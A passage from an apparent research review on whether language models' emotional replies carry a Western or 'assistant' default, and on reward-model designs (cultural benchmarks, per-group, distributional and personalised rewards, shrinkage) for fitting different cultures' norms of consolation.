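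The idea of a Western default draws heavily on an earlier study, *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. It first examined XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that represents text but does not chat. The researchers measured the distances between 271 emotion phrases in English and compared them with the distances between their translations. The English and Japanese distances correlated at 0.06 when they came from separate models, each trained on one language, and at 0.49 when both came from the multilingual model. The researchers conclude that multilingual training makes a model represent other languages more like English, but separately built models would also differ for reasons unrelated to culture.

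They then put 19 questions about situations that cultures view differently to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and eight volunteers rated the answers. English answers seemed the most natural. For Chinese and Japanese, the models did better with an English prompt that named the country than with a prompt in the language itself. The paper compares GPT-4 to an American who speaks fluent Japanese but does not know Japanese culture, though its main example doesn't fit that description well. Asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 called it "fun and exciting", which would be an odd answer from an American too. The answer described "facing off" against the friend, so GPT-4 may have interpreted the question as being about a game.

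### Evidence for an assistant manner

When models write in their own voice, their answers look less American and more like an assistant's. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion. They used a classifier to detect emotions such as anger, joy and optimism, then compared the mix of emotions with the mix in tweets by American liberals and conservatives. Nearly all the models differed from both groups more than the groups differed from each other. The models were somewhat closer to liberals on COVID-19 but leaned towards neither side on abortion.

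When writing about mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed much less anger and disgust, and much more optimism, than liberal or conservative Twitter users. When asked to write a tweet as a liberal or a conservative, most of the instruction-tuned models came closer to people's emotions on COVID-19, but they remained closer to liberals even when writing as conservatives. People who tweet about politics are probably angrier than the average American, so some of the gap may come from using Twitter data. Still, liberals and conservatives both differed from the models in the same direction.

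*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, in both English and Chinese. One task asked how often the model would ideally like to feel each of 39 states. English prompts produced higher ratings for excitement than Chinese prompts, which fits research on Americans, but Chinese prompts did not produce higher ratings for calm. ERNIE rated calm higher than GPT-4o did, but GPT-4o's ratings for excitement were not higher than ERNIE's. Neither the developer's country nor the prompt language consistently reproduced the pattern found in people. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback replaced cultural differences with a very positive "helpful assistant" persona, but comparing two finished models can't isolate the effect of that training.

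Two studies look at something closer to consolation. Park, Kim and Kim, in *Too Polite to be Human*, compared how models and Korean speakers judged empathy in Korean conversations, and found that most models tended to empathise too much. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how Claude answered a request for emotional support in six languages. Every version recommended listening, avoided minimising the problem, asked directly about self-harm and suggested professional help. The replies differed in smaller ways. The Italian ones stressed staying close and thinking things through together, the Spanish ones accompanying the person, and only the German ones gave a crisis line number. The shared structure could come from safety rules about self-harm, and a single request can't show whether Claude would console a mourner the same way everywhere.

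Finished assistants may not all be equally cheerful. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both overestimated how activated people would feel, but GPT-4o chose pleasant, high-arousal emotions too often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose unpleasant ones too often.

The two explanations are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than either does alone. Models usually predict feelings more accurately in English, but their own answers, and those they give in character, tend to be friendlier or more optimistic than people's, including Americans'.

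### How reliable are these measurements?

Small changes in a question can alter a model's apparent culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

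Asking the models to answer as people from particular countries did not work well either. With one published prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and people's was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. A prompt optimised on human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, someone from another country would be a better guide to a population's opinions than a model imitating that population.

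The available answers can even create an apparent preference. When GPT-4o had to favour the lives of people in one of two countries, it appeared to value some nationalities more than others. When it was also given a neutral option, it chose that every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' six-point scale had no midpoint, and their pairwise test forced a choice, so a model with no view about pride and friendliness still had to give an answer that looked like a view.

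These findings concern opinions and values more than emotions, and Khan and colleagues do not argue that all such tests are invalid. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that a model's self-consistency predicted its match with national values better than its language ability did. A result that holds across several formats therefore deserves more trust. The models' preference for engaging emotions in European Americans meets that standard better than their ranking of national expressiveness does.

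Models may also give similar answers for every country because they avoid extremes. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every value scale, unlike the human data. Such caution would match no population, but it would be different from warmth.

### Why answers can't identify the cause

A finished assistant's answers combine what the base model learned with what later training changed. Suppose an assistant writes a warm reply nine times as often as a reserved one. The base model may already have done so, with a reward model that scored both replies equally, or it may have written them equally often, with a reward model that scored the warm reply 0.55 points higher. At the mathematical optimum, that difference produces the nine-to-one ratio if β is 0.25. The assistant's answers would be identical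 in both cases.

The study by He and colleagues included both base models and models trained to follow instructions. Nearly all of them matched the two political groups poorly, so later training can't be the only cause of the mismatch. GPT-3.5 matched people worse than the base models did, which suggests that later training may have added to the problem. But GPT-3.5 also differed from many of the base models in size and training text, and the two kinds of model received different prompts.

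The persona prompt is another possible cause. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the American persona as "a white American person" and as "ethnically European American or Caucasian", while the Mexican and Chilean descriptions did not mention race. They took this wording from the human study, which used it to select participants. A model trained to be careful about race might be less likely to give a white persona strong pride or anger, whatever it had learned about European Americans. Repeating the survey once without the racial description and once without a persona would test this.

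Researchers could examine the reward directly by using an open model whose developers have released the base model, the reward model and the finished assistant. They could give the survey to the language model before and after reinforcement learning, and have the reward model score each possible answer. If the excess friendliness appeared only after reinforcement learning, and the reward model also scored friendlier answers higher, the reward would be the likely source.

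## Can a reward model judge by more than one population's norms?

Developers who want an assistant to suit people with different emotion norms need a reward model that can apply more than one set of norms. Current reward models are fairly good at picking the reply that fits a given culture's customs, but the main test of this doesn't cover emotion. Researchers have proposed several ways to build different norms into the reward itself, with mixed results so far.

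### How well do reward models judge cultural fit?

Zhang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology built CARB, the ten-culture test in which GPT-4o replaced human annotators for the full check. CARB has 8,576 questions in English, Spanish, Arabic, Chinese, Thai, German, Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese and Korean. It treats each language as one culture, so Spain and Mexico share a score, as do Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The questions cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, idioms, and safe replies to offensive text.

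A reward model must pick the one appropriate reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. For many questions, the researchers produced the wrong replies by giving language models reference material about a different culture. One question is which claims about Chinese etiquette are true. The correct reply calls tipping demeaning, and two of the wrong ones call it a polite way to show appreciation.

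Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had the best average score, 76.5%. Like seven of the top ten, it is a generative reward model, a language model that compares the replies in words before choosing one. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, scored 73.0%. The top score was 85.3% in German but only 70.4% in Arabic. Models did best on safety and worst on values.

None of CARB's four domains is about emotional appropriateness, though a few questions concern manners, such as how to decline a colleague's invitation. A reward model could therefore do well on CARB and still misjudge whether a German mourner wants to be cheered up.

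The correct answers also depend heavily on written guides to each culture. The annotators were students who learned about a culture from the source material before judging the replies. The paper's main text reports over 80% agreement, but an appendix gives 72% for whether the chosen replies were appropriate.

### Do the models rely on surface cues?

Zhang and colleagues altered correct replies to 300 questions in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish to see what changed the scores. One of the original replies began by explaining that Chinese people value collectivism.

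| Change to the reply | Example | Should it matter much? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the central idea | The Chinese value individualism | Yes |
| Remove the cultural label | "People" instead of "the Chinese" | No |
| Translate the reply | Spanish instead of Chinese | No |
| Reword it | Same content, different phrasing | No |

Only three of the ten reward models the researchers examined responded mainly to the central idea. The other seven models' scores depended more on surface features, which the researchers see as a sign that most reward models lack real cultural understanding.

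That conclusion is a little too strong. Someone who asks a question in Chinese may have good reason to dislike an answer in Spanish, and removing "Chinese" from a reply about China makes it less clear. Rewording best isolates a surface cue, and it had the smallest effect.

The researchers also checked whether a reply kept its score when translated into other languages. A reward model built on Qwen was most consistent when the question was in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent when it was in English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this comes from the mix of languages in the base models' training text.

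### Writing cultural criteria before judging

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model to write weighted criteria for a good reply, explain them, and only then compare two replies. The instructions ask it to consider cultural awareness where relevant. Its training reward has two parts:

- **Correctness:** +1 if the final verdict matches the correct answer and −1 if it doesn't.
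- **Usefulness of the criteria:** how much more probable the correct verdict becomes after the model has written its reasoning than it was without any.

In one example, the model had to decide whether Chinese guests customarily arrive on time or a little late. The untrained model chose "a little late", while the trained model chose "on time", the benchmark's answer. But the trained model's criteria were accuracy (60%), relevance (30%) and completeness (10%), which would suit a question about any country. The example is therefore clearer evidence that the trained model knew more about Chinese etiquette than that it judged by local standards.

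Think-as-Locals raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of that gain probably came from the training data. Nearly half of the roughly 34,700 training examples were produced by the same process as the benchmark. When the researchers retrained a rival reasoning model on their data, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, 3.3 points below Think-as-Locals.

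Written criteria would still be useful for judging consolation, because people from the culture concerned could read them and object. To train a reward model to apply such criteria, developers would need to know which consoling replies people in each place prefer, and CARB does not provide that information.

### Separate rewards for groups

Developers could instead train one reward model per group, using only that group's choices. For group *g*, training minimises

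loss_*g* = − sum over *g*'s choices of ln σ(*r_g*(chosen reply) − *r_g*(rejected reply))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the earlier example of pooled ratings, this would give group B a reward model that favours acknowledging grief, instead of one that follows group A's preference for cheering the person up.

In the nearest recent result, Ali and colleagues trained language models, rather than reward models, on different groups' ratings and found modest gaps in emotional awareness. With a separate reward model for each group, a developer would have to know which group each user belongs to. Many users belong to several groups, and a reward model for young Catholic women in Mexico City would have far fewer ratings to learn from than one for Mexicans in general.

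### Describing the user to the reward model

A single reward model can also take a description of the user, *d*, as part of its input:

P(A preferred to B, given *d*) = σ(*r*(A, *d*) − *r*(B, *d*))

Only the difference between two replies' scores counts, so a user description that changes both scores equally has no effect. The model has to learn which replies suit which users, so its training data must include people with different descriptions who made different choices.

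Elle tested whether existing reward models could use such descriptions without further training. The prompts described people from 180 demographic groups with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question and its answer. The descriptions barely changed the rewards, and most models matched a group's opinions better without them. With descriptions, two of the five models tested for stereotypes became more likely to reward stereotyped sentences, and one became less likely.

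Most of Elle's data date from 2024, and the models were ordinary reward models not designed to use a user's background. The results are a good reason not to rely on prompting alone, but a model trained with descriptions of users' backgrounds might do better.

### Predicting a range of judgements

A distributional reward model predicts how much people's judgements of a reply vary, as well as their average. One version gives each reply a mean score μ and a standard deviation *s*. If the scores follow independent bell curves, then

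P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose the cheering reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because some mourners love it and others hate it. The acknowledging reply has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The cheering reply has the higher mean, and about 60% of people would prefer it. But its 10th percentile is −1.56, compared with −0.14 for the acknowledging reply, so a developer who most wanted to avoid hurting people could choose the acknowledging reply.

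Comparisons alone can't fully determine these numbers, because doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave the formula's probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels of reply quality to the comparisons. It also notes that Frick's 2025 model of this kind performed about as well as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Predicting disagreement therefore need not make a reward model less accurate, but it doesn't show which users would hate the cheering reply.

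### Personal rewards from a few examples

Personal reward models try to learn each user's preferences from that user's own choices. A method called LoRe gives everyone the same small set of basic reward functions and learns how much weight each person places on them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In a new version, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

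*r_u*(reply) = sum over *k* of (*w_k* + *δ_uk*) × *b_k*(reply)

Here *b_k* is a basic reward function, *w_k* is its weight for the whole population, and *δ_uk* is user *u*'s departure from that weight. Suppose one function measures optimism and another measures acknowledgement of loss. The cheering reply scores 2 on optimism and 0 on acknowledgement, and the acknowledging reply scores 0 and 2. With population weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the cheering reply wins by 1.2 to 0.8. If a user's departures are −0.5 and +0.3, her weights become 0.1 and 0.7, and the acknowledging reply wins by 1.4 to 0.2. The combined weights can also be negative, so the model can represent someone who dislikes optimism.

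The researchers tested this on PRISM and on 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, their method predicted about 67% of unseen choices correctly, compared with 64% for the original reward model. But the whole gain came from the shared weights. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and even people who had supplied more than 200 comparisons did not benefit from the personal terms. For new users, learning from five comparisons was 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights, and the difference shrank towards zero with more comparisons.

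Eldagla and colleagues checked that the method could find personal preferences when they were present. For invented users with sharply different tastes, a user's own reward was about 40 points more accurate than another user's. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method may still miss weaker preferences or ones the underlying reward model does not represent clearly.

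These results are discouraging for personal rewards in general but less so for emotional support, because most of the raters' conversations were not about grief. People who agree on what makes a good explanation of tax law may disagree about how to console someone. LoRe's earlier, better results call for caution, because its developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a data preparation error had affected the published accuracies.

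### A cultural reward designed for emotion

Pussadeniya, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2025), in *Affective-CARA*, propose a reward aimed directly at culturally appropriate emotional replies:

reward = α × cultural fit + β × emotional fit + γ × user feedback

Cultural fit measures how closely a reply resembles suitable responses in a database of cultures and emotions. Emotional fit measures whether the reply's valence, arousal and dominance follow the expected course of the conversation. The weights α, β and γ change with the cultural context.

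The database starts from StereoKG, a collection of 4,722 entries recording stereotypes about five religious groups and five nationalities. Pussadeniya and colleagues say they include stereotypes so that the system can recognise and reduce them. But they measure bias by whether each culture appears equally often, so a database with equal numbers of stereotypes about every group would score perfectly. The valence scores come partly from established lexicons, which could bring the original raters' judgements back into the reward.

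Affective-CARA reports an average of 4.82 out of 5 for emotional appropriateness, compared with 3.12 for a general language model, but gives no details of the people who rated the replies. It also claims a 39% improvement over standard training on human feedback, although its comparison shows a rise from 4.12 to 4.82, or 17%. The 87% success rate it reports separately comes from a simulated evaluation. Several references are wrong. For example, it cites a paper about galaxies as the source of a commonsense database. The paper shows what a culture-specific emotion reward might contain, but its results are too unreliable to show that the approach works.

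### Does using nationality stereotype people?

A reward model that relies on nationality may treat a common answer as the only correct one. One CARB question asks the model to play a Japanese person and rate, from 1 to 10, whether science and technology make life healthier and easier. The reply marked correct agrees, with a rating of about 8, in line with survey data from 1,353 people in Japan. All three replies marked wrong are sceptical of technology. Some Japanese people are sceptical too, but a reward model trained on this question would learn to reject a reply that expresses their view.

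The same mistake could be worse in emotional support. Americans' and Germans' responses overlapped a great deal in Koopmann-Holm's study, so an assistant that assumed every German wanted to dwell on a loss would often be wrong.

Defenders of conditioning can reply that a model with no information about culture still applies somebody's norms, usually without any statement of whose they are. They can also treat nationality as a weak starting point. As an invented example, suppose 60% of German mourners and 45% of American mourners want a reply that acknowledges their grief. A user writes, "Please don't tell me it gets better," which is four times as likely to come from someone who wants that kind of reply as from someone who doesn't. The probability that she wants it rises to 86% if she is German and 77% if she is American, so her words change the estimate more than her nationality does.

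*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tries to avoid assigning each demographic group a single view. It has a language model generate several perspectives within each group, predict a range of opinions from each perspective, and combine the predictions. A similar method could help a reward model represent disagreement among Germans. But a language model generates the perspectives, so they could all be versions of the same stereotype.

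Asking the user would often be simpler. The assistant could ask the bereaved woman whether she wants to talk about her father or get help with work. It then wouldn't have to guess her background, and Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that a guess based on a handful of past choices may be no better than a general default. But some people are reluctant to ask for support directly, and a person in distress may not know what would help. A brief offer she can ignore would be better than making her state a preference before she gets any comfort.

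### What if a group has little data?

Suppose 30% of a small group prefers the cheering reply. If a developer asks only five members, there is a 16% chance that most will choose it, and the group's reward model would then learn the minority's preference.

Statisticians often deal with this through shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average for everyone. A simple version gives a group's estimate a weight of *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the group's number of ratings and *k* controls the strength of the pull. If *k* is 20, a group with five ratings gets a weight of 0.2. Suppose the group's ratings favour the acknowledging reply by 0.85 points, while the general population favours the cheering one by 0.66. The combined estimate then favours the cheering reply by 0.36 points. With the same averages, it would favour the acknowledging reply only if the group had at least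 16 ratings.

Shrinkage therefore reduces noise in the estimates of small groups' norms by pulling them toward the majority's, which is a serious drawback if those norms really are different. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to individual raters, adjusting a shared reward model's scores for each of 1,394 people in PRISM. For emotional support, developers could reduce this pull toward the majority by collecting extra ratings from small groups on the few kinds of reply where norms are likely to differ.

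### Who decides which norms to follow?

Some emotion norms can harm the people expected to follow them. If a grieving man's community expects men to hide their grief, a reward model that favors what the community approves of might give a higher score to a reply that tells him to be strong. He may want that advice, or he may have turned to an assistant because nobody around him lets him grieve.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a personal reward model for each of many annotators and using them as a jury, with a stage of "democratic filtering". This would make the choice of norms more open than it is under a developer's private guidelines. But it creates the jurors with methods such as LoRe, and if the personal parts of those models contain little reliable information, the jurors may differ mainly by chance. A jury drawn from the man's community could also vote for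 the norm that harms him.

How a system combines groups can also decide the result. *Demographic Pluralism* compares its usual group weights with equal and inverse weights. For the earlier groups A and B, the cheering reply would get 66% support with groups weighted by size, 52.5% with equal weights, and 39% with the size weights reversed. More preference data would make these percentages more precise but could not show which weights are fair.

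A reasonable compromise is to let users choose the tone of support while developers keep a few fixed rules for serious danger. The man could ask the assistant to encourage him to stay composed, but it should still ask about his safety if he mentions suicide, even if his community considers the subject shameful. Developers would have to publish those rules so that users know whose judgement has overridden their own.
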